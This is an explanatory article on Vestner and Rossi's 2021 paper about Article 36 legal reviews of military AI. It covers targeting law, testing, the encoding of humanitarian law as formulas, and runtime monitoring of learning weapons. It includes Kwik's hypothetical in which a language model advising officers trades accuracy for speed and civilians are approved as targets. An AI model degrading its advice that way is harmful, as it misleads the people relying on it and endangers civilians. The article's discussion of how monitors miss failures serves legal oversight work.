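# "Legal Reviews of War Algorithms" by Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi

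## What is a legal review of a weapon, and what did Vestner and Rossi ask about it?

*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) is an article by Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi about how states check military artificial intelligence (AI) against international law. It appeared in volume 97 of *International Law Studies*, the journal of the Stockton Center for International Law at the US Naval War College. Vestner headed the Security and Law Programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officers, and Rossi was his colleague there. (The centre's current web page for the article wrongly credits Ellie Templeton, a former research assistant, instead of Rossi.) States already have a procedure for checking new weapons, called a legal review, and Vestner and Rossi asked whether existing practice suits AI. They argue that it does only with changes. If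 a system plays a part in targeting, they say, reviewers must also apply the rules on how forces carry out attacks. Because AI is hard to predict, reviewers also need the engineers' tests, so much so that legal and technical assessment become one. Vestner and Rossi conclude that reviews matter more for AI than for traditional weapons, because a system's legality deserves more attention the more people rely on it.

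### How a review works

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict, and one of its oldest principles limits which weapons armies may use. In the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) handbook *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, Lawand (2006) traces the idea of assessing new arms to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The modern duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that applies to that state, would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances".

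The words "some or all" mean that a reviewer who has found one lawful use for a weapon must still identify any unlawful uses. The reference to other international law brings in human rights and environmental law where they are relevant. The Protocol prescribes no procedure for the review and does not define "weapon", "means" or "method".

Lawyers have drawn the missing definitions from state practice. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, defines a weapon as an instrument for conducting attacks, which IHL defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Parts integral to the weapon also count. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would review a missile's targeting sensor together with the missile. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method of warfare is the general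 way forces use weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attack by a swarm of AI-enabled drones, as opposed to a particular unit's tactics on a particular day.

A state must review a weapon even while only studying it, though Buchan accepts a light review at that stage and a more intensive one once development starts. If a government is developing surveillance software for its police and then sees a use for it in war, it must review the software at that point. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on the verdict of another state whose forces already use the weapon. Material changes to an existing weapon also make it "new", which is awkward for systems that keep learning after release.

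Opinions differ on who should conduct the reviews. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, calls for, at a minimum, a permanent procedure that is mandatory for all arms development and procurement. Some states have committees drawn from the armed forces and the defence and foreign ministries, while others give the task to one department or to a service's senior lawyer. In the US Army, the National Security Law Division conducts reviews on behalf of the Judge Advocate General, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Buchan reads Article 36 more loosely and argues that an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could satisfy it. However, he doubts that a commander could review a complex AI system without access to the engineers.

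The reviewers first look for a specific prohibition, such as the treaty bans on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. If they find none, they turn to the general rules that apply to every weapon. Where neither treaty nor custom covers the case, the ICRC also considers the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, known together as the Martens clause. Buchan treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules, not as a separate test. At every stage the reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use, because a soldier can misuse almost anything and a review that had to rule out all misuse would never approve a weapon.

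A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or rejection, and reviewers may also demand changes to the design. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Rather than reject the vehicle, a reviewer can approve it with conditions on speed, terrain and weather. These conditions can go into the operating procedures, and commanders then have to observe them.

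All of this happens inside the state concerned. According to a 2019 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, the drafting committee's rapporteur held that a state's determination is not binding internationally. States also tend to keep their reviews secret for national security reasons, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a review was rigorous or even took place.

### Weapons law and targeting law

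Weapons law governs the nature of a weapon. An ordinary high-explosive artillery shell is lawful because it does not cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, a crew can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and it will not do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Targeting law governs how the crew uses the shell. The crew must aim at a military objective (distinction), must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage (proportionality), and must do everything feasible to reduce that harm (precautions). A crew that fires the shell at an ammunition depot in open country may well be acting lawfully. If it shells a crowded market to kill one sentry, it breaks targeting law even though the shell is a lawful weapon.

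Reviews have traditionally centred on weapons law, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* also observes. A practical reason is that ministry officials cannot know, years before a battle, how many civilians will be near a target, while the commander knows or can try to find out.

Legal reviews were never completely separate from targeting law. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, whom Buchan quotes, give the example of a mortar. Its reviewers recommend that crews not fire it at objectives among civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk. Targeting law shapes that approval, but a person must still look at the target and apply the rule.

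Vestner and Rossi focus on systems that take over some of that work. If software selects the target or estimates the civilian harm, a review that covers only the warhead leaves out the component most likely to cause an unlawful attack. They therefore want reviewers to assess such systems against targeting law as well. Vestner still held this view four years later. In a 2025 Lieber Institute post also titled *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, he and Nicolò Borgesano say that the review should include targeting rules when a system performs targeting assessments autonomously.

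The proposal seems to be a sound reading of the treaty. Article 36 refers to anything the Protocol prohibits, and the Protocol contains the targeting rules, so states could adopt the proposal without negotiating a new text. Carrying it out is harder, because a reviewer cannot decide in advance whether a future attack will be proportionate. The reviewer can only find out how reliably a system handles the situations it will probably meet, which takes testing that lawyers do not do themselves.

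The proposal also raises the question of whose compliance is under review. In a blog post, the ICRC (2019) insisted that the targeting rules address the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that an AI weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by its nature. Taken literally, the idea of a system's "compliance" with targeting law conflicts with this position, since software has no legal duties. The two are consistent if the review assesses whether people who use the system can still meet their own obligations, which seems the better way to understand the proposal.

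### How many states carry out reviews

More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I. *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site The Strategist, reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. In the Asia-Pacific region, only Australia and New Zealand were on record as doing so. Buchan still relies on the figure of fewer than 20 in 2026 and infers that many parties probably do not meet their obligation to conduct reviews.

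The number of states known to have review procedures has always been low. In 2006 Lawand listed six that had shown the ICRC the instruments establishing theirs: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom said they carried out reviews but did not hand over their instructions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2017) warned that having so few formal mechanisms could undermine Article 36's capacity to control new military technology. Because of secrecy, the true number may be somewhat higher than the known one, but it would have to be many times higher to approach 170.

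Interested governments have made some progress. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a March 2025 meeting in Geneva at which government experts described how their countries review autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The meeting was the third in a series that began in Sydney in 2023. Such exchanges can improve the reviews of states that already conduct them, but they do not oblige other states to start.

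The United States is not a party to the Protocol, yet it has had a formal review mechanism since 1974, three years before the treaty existed. It conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Customary law arises from general practice that states accept as legally required, and it can bind states that are not party to a treaty. Israel, also not a party to the Protocol, takes a similar position. It praises legal reviews as the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a customary duty.

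When most states have joined a treaty, their conduct under it is weak evidence of customary law, because they may only be complying with the treaty. The practice of states outside the treaty then becomes especially important, and the two non-parties known to conduct weapons reviews do not describe them as a customary obligation.

The ICRC instead derives a general duty to review new weapons from every state's obligation to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but he thinks it requires a review only against IHL. Article 36 goes further, since it requires review from the study stage and against all the international law that applies to the state. Vestner and Borgesano, in their post for the Lieber Institute, also call the question open and see evidence for a narrower customary rule. The scope of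 a review by a state outside the Protocol therefore depends largely on that state's own policy.

### What counts as a war algorithm

The term "war algorithm" comes from a 2016 report by Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC). The report defines it as any algorithm that is expressed in computer code, put into effect through a constructed system, and capable of operating in relation to armed conflict. The constructed system might be a gun turret, a missile system or a vehicle.

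PILAC introduced the term "war algorithm" because it found that the debate about "autonomous weapon systems" had stalled, with states and scholars unable to agree on what such a system was. Some meant an automated component of an existing weapon, others a platform that could sense, learn and launch attacks. The word "weapon" also excluded other possible wartime uses of algorithms, such as guarding detainees, providing medical care or running logistics. And because much of the technology is modular, with the same components serving many purposes, PILAC feared that focusing on weapons alone might frustrate attempts at regulation.

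The concept of a war algorithm therefore covers more than Article 36 does. Software that schedules ambulances in a war zone could be a war algorithm without being a weapon, means or method of warfare, so Article 36 would not require a review. The difficult cases are systems that help people choose targets but do not fire weapons themselves. Lawyers call these decision-support systems, and whether states must review them depends mostly on what counts as a "means" of warfare.

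Buchan examines three systems that Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023, relying on accounts by journalists and Human Rights Watch. Lavender sifts data to mark people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel similarly marks buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. According to these accounts, humans make the final decision to attack in each case. Buchan still classes all three as means of warfare, because they feed the targeting process and so directly affect offensive capability. His definition excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate, although the line will blur once planners use the same map to prepare a strike. Klaudia Klonowska, whose earlier study he cites, considered it sufficient that such tools are at least methods of warfare, since Article 36 covers those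 too.

Neither argument applies to the United States. Its policy requires review of "weapons or weapon systems" and, as Buchan reads it, does not cover means and methods more generally. On that reading, a tool like Lavender would need an American legal review only if officials regarded it as an integral part of a weapon.

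## Why did they want lawyers and engineers to assess AI systems together?

Vestner and Rossi argue that if a system takes over part of a targeting decision, its review must cover targeting law. To apply that law in advance, reviewers must predict how the system will behave. The evidence for this comes from verification and validation, which engineers normally complete before the lawyers start. And since a system can only follow rules that someone has translated into technical specifications, they conclude that the legal and technical assessments "conflate into one".

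The claim about targeting law has wide support. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, argued in 2018 that a review of autonomous attack technology should assess whether its users can still comply with the targeting rules. The Lieber Institute post on military AI also lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among the rules that may become relevant.

How much targeting law a review needs depends on what the system does. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates legal qualification from classification and from identification or location. If a tool only locates a person analysts have already judged a lawful target, its reviewers mainly need to know whether it finds the right person. If it also classifies people as combatants, they need to know how often it misclassifies civilians as combatants.

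### The predictability problem

Engineers can fire a few hundred artillery shells and learn fairly well where the next thousand will land. Software that classifies people is much harder to predict, and Buchan gives several reasons. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network produced a given output, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be incomplete, synthetic or biased, and the system may encounter scenes unlike any it was trained on. A system that keeps learning can develop new behaviour. An enemy can hack the software or deceive it, for example by altering a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport.

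Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, doubts that better testing could ever remove the problem, because a battlefield presents an almost unlimited range of inputs. He imagines a drone tested on the clothing typical of a region. It kills several civilians because it misreads a traditional pattern, but only when its camera captures the pattern from one angle that nobody tested. In another case he imagines, officers under pressure ask a language model for advice on targets and word their questions urgently. The model's answers start to come at the expense of accuracy for the sake of speed, and the officers approve targets who are in fact civilians. Kwik does not think the reviewers or the users in these cases were careless.

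These cases are hypothetical, so we can't use them to estimate how often testing misses failures of this kind. They do rule out reading Vestner and Rossi as requiring a complete forecast of a system's behaviour, since hardly any AI system could pass such a review. Reviewers only assess normal or expected use, and for that they can rely on how often the system errs, under which conditions and with what consequences. These figures come from tests and hold only for conditions similar to those tested.

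### What engineers' tests can and cannot tell a lawyer

Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose where people will use it. A camera specified to recognise rifles may do so almost perfectly and pass verification. But if an army uses it to find combatants in a district where herders carry rifles, it should fail validation, because many people with rifles there are civilians. Noticing this requires knowing both what the camera detects and whom the law protects.

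In the usual order of work, the engineers finish their tests and hand the results to the lawyers. The danger is that they have measured the wrong thing. Here is a made-up illustration, which is not Vestner and Rossi's. Among 1,000 people in a town, 10 are combatants. A classifier correctly flags 99% of combatants and wrongly flags only 1% of civilians. It will flag about 10 of the 10 combatants and about 10 of the 990 civilians, so roughly half of the people it flags are civilians. With the same classifier and the same error rates, the result changes greatly with the number of combatants in the town:

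| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 10 | 91% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |

Even if an engineer accurately reports an error rate of 1%, that figure alone does not show whether the system can distinguish combatants from civilians. The lawyer also needs to know what share of the flagged people are civilians, which depends on where commanders will use the system. In the town with 10 combatants, the classifier can wrongly flag only about 0.11% of civilians if no more than one in ten flagged people is to be a civilian. An analyst may catch most of the mistakes by checking each flag against independent information, but not if they trust the machine too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

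A lawyer who joins the project only after testing can do little about such a gap except ask for more tests. Vestner and Rossi, like some other writers, therefore want technologists and lawyers to contribute to both development and legal assessment from the earliest stages (pp. 533–534). This means that the review runs alongside the engineering work instead of following it, and that a review body made up only of lawyers is not enough.

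In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) similarly argues for involving testers early, because developers refine machine-learning models continually and evaluation has to keep pace from the beginning. It also recommends supplementing physical trials with formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous techniques for analysing a system. Formal methods can show that a program never breaks a rule that engineers have stated precisely, but not that the rule is the right one.

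A lawyer who helped write the specification may find it awkward to reject the finished system two years later. A state could reduce this problem by having a second lawyer, from outside the project, make the final determination.

The argument also works only if proper engineering tests exist. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, published by Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that developers are building and deploying some AI-enabled systems, including decision-support tools, outside established systems engineering practice. Lawyers reviewing such a tool may have few reliable test results to work from.

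### Turning the law into specifications

The idea of translating targeting law for machines was already under discussion when Vestner and Rossi wrote. Ashley Deeks, who commented on a draft of their article, had published a paper in 2020 on the first steps towards coding the law of armed conflict. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, later worked out what the translation might do to the law itself. (The working paper has since become a chapter in a 2026 book.)

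The current legal standard is what a reasonable commander, acting in good faith, would decide on the information available. A program needs a more precise standard, and Vestner expects a shift towards statistical certainty at levels that armed forces set in advance. His clearest example is the IHL rule that an attacker must presume a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The treaty does not say how much doubt is enough. Vestner suggests that armed forces would have to set a minimum level of certainty that the person is not a civilian, such as 80%, and that it could never be below 50%. They might likewise class a precaution as not feasible if it had less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and carried a major military disadvantage.

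Vestner expects other concepts to change too. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether they are doing so depends partly on how their acts relate to the conflict and so, in practice, on what they seem to intend. Software would probably infer this from observable behaviour. Vestner also thinks the new definitions will spread to decisions made without AI, because it is simpler for an army to use one set of definitions throughout. There is some precedent for this, as armed forces already use computer tools to estimate how many civilians an attack may kill, although the commander still decides whether that number is acceptable.

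Vestner calls this process the "objectivisation" of the law. The term is reasonable if it means only that a state has to write down its thresholds. Writing them down doesn't make them correct, because choosing 80% instead of 95% is a legal and moral decision about how much risk civilians should bear. At the 50% floor, an army could attack a group in which almost half the people were civilians, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. A threshold is also useful only if the probability compared with it is accurate. In the town with 10 combatants, a flagged person has a 50% chance of being a combatant. To reach 80%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only 0.25% of civilians instead of 1%.

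Kwik, Zurek and van Engers tried to write the targeting rules as formulas in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. They give each possible attack a score for expected incidental harm to civilians (IH) and one for military advantage (MA). The attack passes the proportionality test if IH/MA ≤ *p*, where *p* is the highest acceptable ratio. To minimise harm, the system chooses the option with the lowest ratio. Another formula covers the rule that an attacker choosing between targets of similar military advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

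The design by Kwik and colleagues has two parts. One part, which may use opaque neural networks, works out the available options, predicts the results and scores them. The other applies the legal tests in explicit steps that a person can inspect. They would verify the predictive part statistically, module by module and for a specific purpose, and would subject the legal tests to formal and legal verification. This comes close to the joint assessment that Vestner and Rossi describe.

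The formulas also contain legal judgements that are easy to miss. No treaty gives a value for *p*. The scores would come from a model trained on the ratings of human annotators, who would in effect be deciding how much a civilian life counts against a captured bridge. The formula for minimising harm can also select the more harmful attack. Suppose one attack scores 10 for harm and 100 for advantage, and another scores 2 and 15. The system selects the first, with five times the harm, because its ratio of harm to advantage is lower. Some lawyers might accept that choice, but others would say that the attacker should have taken the less harmful option if it was feasible. The formula for choosing between targets makes the system select the second target whenever the formula's conditions are not met, even if the two targets offer very different advantages and the treaty rule therefore does not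 apply. A programmer might well miss that mistake, and a lawyer would have to look at the formula to catch it.

Kwik and colleagues present the design as exploratory and do not claim that anyone could build all of it. They accept that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, and expect earlier success with narrower tasks such as distinguishing military from civilian aircraft.

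### How reliable must a system be?

Even perfect test results would not settle how well a system must perform. Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson found in 2012 that the standard was unclear even for human attackers. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had asked for "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, while at least two states had written "reasonable certainty" into their rules of engagement. A handbook from San Remo instead called for identification by visual or technical means.

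Belief is a state of mind, so "reasonable belief" is hard to apply to software. One can still ask whether it was reasonable for the commander to rely on a particular system in a particular place, given its test results. That keeps the legal duty with a person, but it does not give engineers a numerical target.

A common alternative is to compare the machine with people. International Weapons Review, a weapons-law consultancy, proposed in 2017 that a system should at least match a trained human operator and do better where possible. To apply this standard, somebody has to decide which operator to compare it with, how tired that person is and how much time they have. Even with the same error rate, a system may do more harm than an analyst, because if it assesses a hundred times as many people, it will make a hundred times as many mistakes. Its mistakes may also repeat, as in Kwik's drone example,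 where several platoons suffer the same failure because they use the same model. Marta Bo, in a reply for the *Harvard National Security Journal*, disputes both the comparison and the claim that autonomous weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy compared with humans.

James Farrant and Christopher Ford argued in 2017 that the acceptable level of reliability depends on how a failure would affect compliance with the rule in question. This is probably the most useful approach for a reviewer, because a single accuracy score does not distinguish between overlooking a tank, which is a military failure, and mistaking an ambulance for a tank, which may cause an unlawful attack. However, the approach requires setting several thresholds for each system, and states have not agreed on any.

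### Buchan's objection

Buchan's account of Article 36 is in some tension with this. He holds that the article requires a legal review, not a technical, ethical, policy or economic one. Reviewers do not have to be technologists, but they must understand the system well enough to follow how its developers trained it and what the tests found. Experts can help them, either as members of the review committee or as outside advisers. Those experts must satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict it to defensive use or stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or reject it.

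Buchan also thinks that commanders are often best placed to apply the rules that depend on context. A soldier who fires into dense woodland merely because she hears rustling probably commits an indiscriminate attack. If she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports warn of an ambush from those trees, the same shot is probably lawful. Buchan therefore wants reviewers to give commanders guidance as well as conditions. For Where's Daddy?, the Israeli system that tracks people to their homes, he wants the review to warn of the risk of excessive civilian harm. It would also require commanders to estimate that risk carefully before every attack, and to consider waiting until fewer civilians were present or using a less destructive munition.

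Buchan agrees with Vestner and Rossi that lawyers should work closely with engineers, and that a lawyer cannot assess a complex AI system from the documents alone. They disagree about whether a separate legal judgment is still needed at the end, and Buchan seems right that it is. If tests show that a system wrongly flags 1% of civilians, someone still has to judge whether the law allows that. The paper's phrase "conflate into one" goes too far if it means that passing the engineering tests makes a system lawful. Vestner has since used milder wording. In their 2025 post, he and Borgesano write that reviews involve legal, military and technical perspectives, and that tests "may contribute" to the legal evaluation. They add that realistic simulations remain hard to build.

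However, Buchan's own example of the armed vehicle, accurate only at low speed and in good conditions, shows how hard it is to separate legal from technical work. The reviewer can set a numerical speed limit only because engineers measured accuracy at different speeds. If the weather turns while the vehicle is out of contact, no commander can apply the lawyer's condition, so engineers would have to build it into the software as a technical specification. Buchan's approach suits systems in which a person decides on each strike. The more a system decides after launch, the less a commander's judgment can make up for gaps in the review, and the stronger Vestner and Rossi's case becomes.

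### Borrowing from AI guidelines

Reviewers who want to work this way need instructions, and the older guidance was not written for software that learns. Vestner and Rossi suggest that new guidance could draw on the AI guidelines that states and companies were then producing. Their abstract does not name any, but several date from that period. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended a set of principles in 2019 after consulting computer scientists, human rights experts and the public. The department adopted five ethical principles in 2020, and Singapore's defence ministry followed with four preliminary ones in 2021, according to *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague.

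The American principles are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A legal reviewer could turn traceability and reliability into questions for the developers. Traceability requires auditable methods and data sources, and reliability requires well-defined uses and testing within them. But Buchan distinguishes legal from ethical review, and a system can satisfy a ministry's principles and still break targeting law. The principles can therefore help reviewers decide what evidence to request, but not whether it is sufficient.

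Newer documents have mostly added detail to the early principles rather than replacing them. The United States published a strategy for implementing its principles in 2022, and a political declaration on responsible military AI followed in 2023. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a US defence toolkit for responsible AI (RAI), breaks the work into steps, such as collecting measurements of trust and assurance and planning when to update the assessments. Australia has come closer to what Vestner and Rossi had in mind. Its April 2024 guide to legal reviews covers autonomous weapons specifically and allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful subject to stated considerations for its use.

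## How can a system that keeps learning or being updated be reviewed?

Engineers' test results apply to the version of the software they tested. With offline learning, a system finishes learning before it enters service and then stays the same until somebody changes it, so the results still apply. With online learning, the system keeps learning in service and may come to behave differently from the version that lawyers approved.

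McFarland and Assaad (2023), in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, argue that if a weapon that learns in use were reviewed only once, before deployment, the reviewers would need to foresee every event that might lead it to learn something, work out how its behaviour would change, and be confident that the changed behaviour was still lawful. In effect, they would be reviewing the learning algorithm and every weapon it could turn into. Since nobody can test every combination of events and responses, McFarland and Assaad think such a review may be infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained learning systems.

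Armed forces already accept some risk that equipment will malfunction or people will make mistakes, as long as they have taken steps to reduce it, so Vestner and Rossi do not object to unpredictability as such. With online learning, however, the risk can change after lawyers have assessed it.

Retraining a fixed model is easier to review. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a case in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons' sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives, and the other side responds with a software update. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, who describe the discussion in their Lieber Institute post on reviews at the tactical edge, think forces will sometimes have to make such updates within hours. That leaves lawyers little time, but the update is still a finished product. Engineers can test it, and lawyers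 can look at the results, before anyone loads it onto a weapon.

The engineers would have to test more than whether the model recognises tanks with tyres, because retraining can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. The new model might, for example, start to misclassify lorries loaded with tyres as tanks. With online learning, nobody finishes a version and decides to release it, so there is no obvious moment for the tests or the review.

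### Checking a system while it operates

Vestner and Rossi's answer is runtime verification, checking a system against its specification while it is operating. They describe this as a suggestion "gaining growing consensus" (pp. 544–545), in a passage that McFarland and Assaad quote at length. In 2016, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had already supported reviews after deployment, and Farrant and Ford did so in 2017.

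Under the proposal, a state would certify a system before deployment for a limited set of scenarios. The state would acknowledge that this certification was incomplete and that the system might do things nobody intended. Once the system was in use, its developers would monitor it continuously and report to regulators, who could re-evaluate it. The developers would correct the system if necessary.

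Vestner and Rossi expect monitoring to catch violations in real operating conditions, so a state could accept that a system was unpredictable without accepting that it would break the law. They also expect monitoring to help commanders keep control, and argue that no commander would entrust critical functions to a system they could not control.

The proposal borrows its terms from civilian industry, and some are hard to apply to an army. No outside regulator oversees a state's weapons, so the reports would presumably go to the state's own review body. The developer may be a private company with no right to see classified combat records. A state that wanted such monitoring would have to decide in advance, probably in the purchase contract, who collects the data and who may read it.

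A monitor can catch only the problems it can observe. Software can check at once whether a drone has left its permitted area or is about to fire after a deadline. It is much harder to check whether a person the drone has flagged is really a combatant. Suppose reviewers approved the classifier in the town with 10 combatants when it wrongly flagged 0.25% of civilians, and its error rate in service rises to 1%. It would have to assess about 300 civilians to have a 95% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. One wrong flag would be little evidence that the classifier had got worse, because the approved version had a 53% chance of producing at least one among the same 300 people. These figures are invented, and they assume that somebody finds out who each flagged person was, which may be very difficult after an air strike.

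The timing of the check also matters. A monitor that examines each planned shot and blocks those outside set limits can prevent a violation, while one that analyses the day's records in the evening can only reveal it afterwards. Vestner and Rossi's claim that continuous checking would keep an unpredictable system within the law is therefore strongest for monitors that can block an attack, and for rules that engineers have managed to write into the specification. Their claim about control is similarly limited, because an alert helps a commander only if someone can still stop the weapon. Michael Meier, whom McFarland and Assaad quote, argued in 2016 that a weapon that fails to perform as intended should end its activity and prompt its operator for instructions.

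The engineering is still immature. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* proposes a framework that covers online learning, but illustrates it only with a proof-of-concept design for a diagnostic support system. Unlike a weapon, such a system does not have to work while an adversary tries to deceive or destroy it.

### Reviews have to look ahead

The main objection to the proposal is legal. W. Hays Parks, an American authority on weapons reviews, described the Article 36 requirement in 2005 as prospective. The requirement is meant to stop unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. McFarland and Assaad point out that if reviewers examine learned behaviour only after it appears, the army may already have been using the weapon in an unreviewed form.

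Supporters of later reviews can reply that a weapon that has learned new behaviour is a new weapon. States that conduct reviews already treat significantly modified weapons as new, and McFarland and Assaad see no problem in including changes that the system makes to itself. This explains why a later review is needed, but it also strengthens the objection, because if the changed weapon is new, the state should have reviewed it before using it.

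McFarland and Assaad keep repeated reviews but argue that each one must cover the weapon's current behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. If reviewers can be sufficiently certain that the weapon will stay within those bounds, the series of reviews satisfies Article 36. The time between reviews then has to depend on how much and how fast the weapon can learn.

In a hypothetical case, a weapon holds its fire when it detects civilians within 200 metres. Its designers let it learn to shorten that distance by at most one metre a day. Reviewers conclude that the weapon would remain lawful down to 170 metres in the places the army plans to use it. They must then review it again within 30 days, unless the designers prevent the distance from ever falling below 170 metres. If the distance could shrink by two metres a day, the next review would be due within 15 days.

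Real systems seldom have a single number that represents the danger to civilians. In a neural network, a small internal change can have a large effect on what the system does, so limiting the size of the changes may not limit the behaviour. Another method, which the US Office of the Secretary of Defense suggested in 2018, is to build in a separate structure that confines the system to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors" while it runs. The network can then keep learning but cannot act outside those limits. Designers have to include such a structure early in development, which is one more reason for lawyers to join the project at that stage.

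Boothby finds it acceptable for a system to learn to detect civilians more reliably, but unacceptable for it to loosen constraints that reflect targeting law. For everything in between, he wants tests to establish how the learning process is limited and whether all its possible results comply with the law. The distinction is sensible, but one change can fall on both sides of it, as when a system gets better at recognising women and children as civilians but worse at recognising men.

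McFarland and Assaad's proposed fix fits the wording of Article 36, but it gives up much of the advantage of online learning. Reviewers who cannot foresee what a weapon will learn over several years may not be much better at predicting what it will learn in a month, unless engineers severely restrict its learning. A state could instead switch off learning in the field, record what the weapons encounter, retrain the model at a base and review the new version before release. The weapons would adapt more slowly, but this still seems the safer choice for functions that decide whom or what to attack, because each new version would be reviewed before use.

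### Carrying out reviews during a war

Even a well-timed series of reviews would be hard to carry out. McFarland and Assaad doubt that reviewers could always reach a weapon in time during combat, or that armies could reliably supply the needed experts and equipment in the field. Each weapon may also learn from its own experience. If an army's 400 drones all learn separately, it may soon have 400 different weapons. A team that tested one drone a day would need more than a year to test them all, and by then the first ones would have changed again.

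The army could give every drone the same updated model so that one review would cover the whole fleet, but any fault in the model would then affect every drone, as in Kwik's example.

In a 2017 SIPRI study, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen described another possibility, in which a system reports on its own learning so that its user can tell whether it may need a new legal review. Such reports could greatly reduce the number of weapons that people have to inspect, but they would help less with mistakes the system cannot detect. For example, a drone that has come to misread a type of clothing might report only that its confidence in its classifications has risen.

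Changes that people make to weapons already create a bottleneck in the US Army's legal reviews. Under Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid and the National Security Law Division must issue a new one. McKee and Colclough, in their Lieber Institute post, call this centralised process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest that legal advisers in the units could conduct preliminary reviews, with final approval higher up, or that the division could use AI-enabled screening to identify urgent cases. The Army could also review a base system centrally and let lawyers at theatre level review modifications to it.

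That last idea is similar to McFarland and Assaad's solution if the central review states which modifications it covers. Lawyers in the theatre would then only have to decide whether an update stayed within the approved range. Without such a range, they would lack technical help, which is also Buchan's concern about reviews by battlefield commanders.

### When does a change need a new review?

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not specify how much change makes an existing weapon new. No state could repeat a full review every time a learning system adjusted itself, so reviewers need a way to tell which changes require one.

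McFarland and Assaad distinguish between optimising existing behaviour and modifying it. In their example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets learns to aim slightly ahead of a target moving at a certain speed and distance. Its task is the same, but it has become better at it. They count this as optimisation if the improvement does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. No new review is then strictly necessary, although a runtime check may still be prudent. If the weapon learns something that increases the risk to civilians or changes the type of risk, the state needs a new review. The designers could, for instance, prevent the weapon from learning to attack closer to civilians than its original review assumed, even if attacking closer would destroy more targets.

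Buchan argues that a system needs a new review after a "material change", which he judges case by case. Software that passively defends a state's own networks needs a new review if someone modifies it to pursue attackers into their own networks. A drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not need one, because it functions as before. Buchan concludes that states do not have to review AI systems continuously. The British defence ministry's policy, which he quotes, sets a much lower threshold and requires further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

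The Tallinn Manual, in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, contains a similar test. In their 2025 post, Vestner and Borgesano report that the manual requires new reviews after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that leave the operational effects as they were. They propose the same standard for AI but admit that the boundary is difficult to draw in practice. *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons* (Tsagourias and Biggio, 2022) adds that if an update does not significantly alter a cyber weapon's properties or functions, the commander should still review the weapon before use, but the state need not repeat the Article 36 review.

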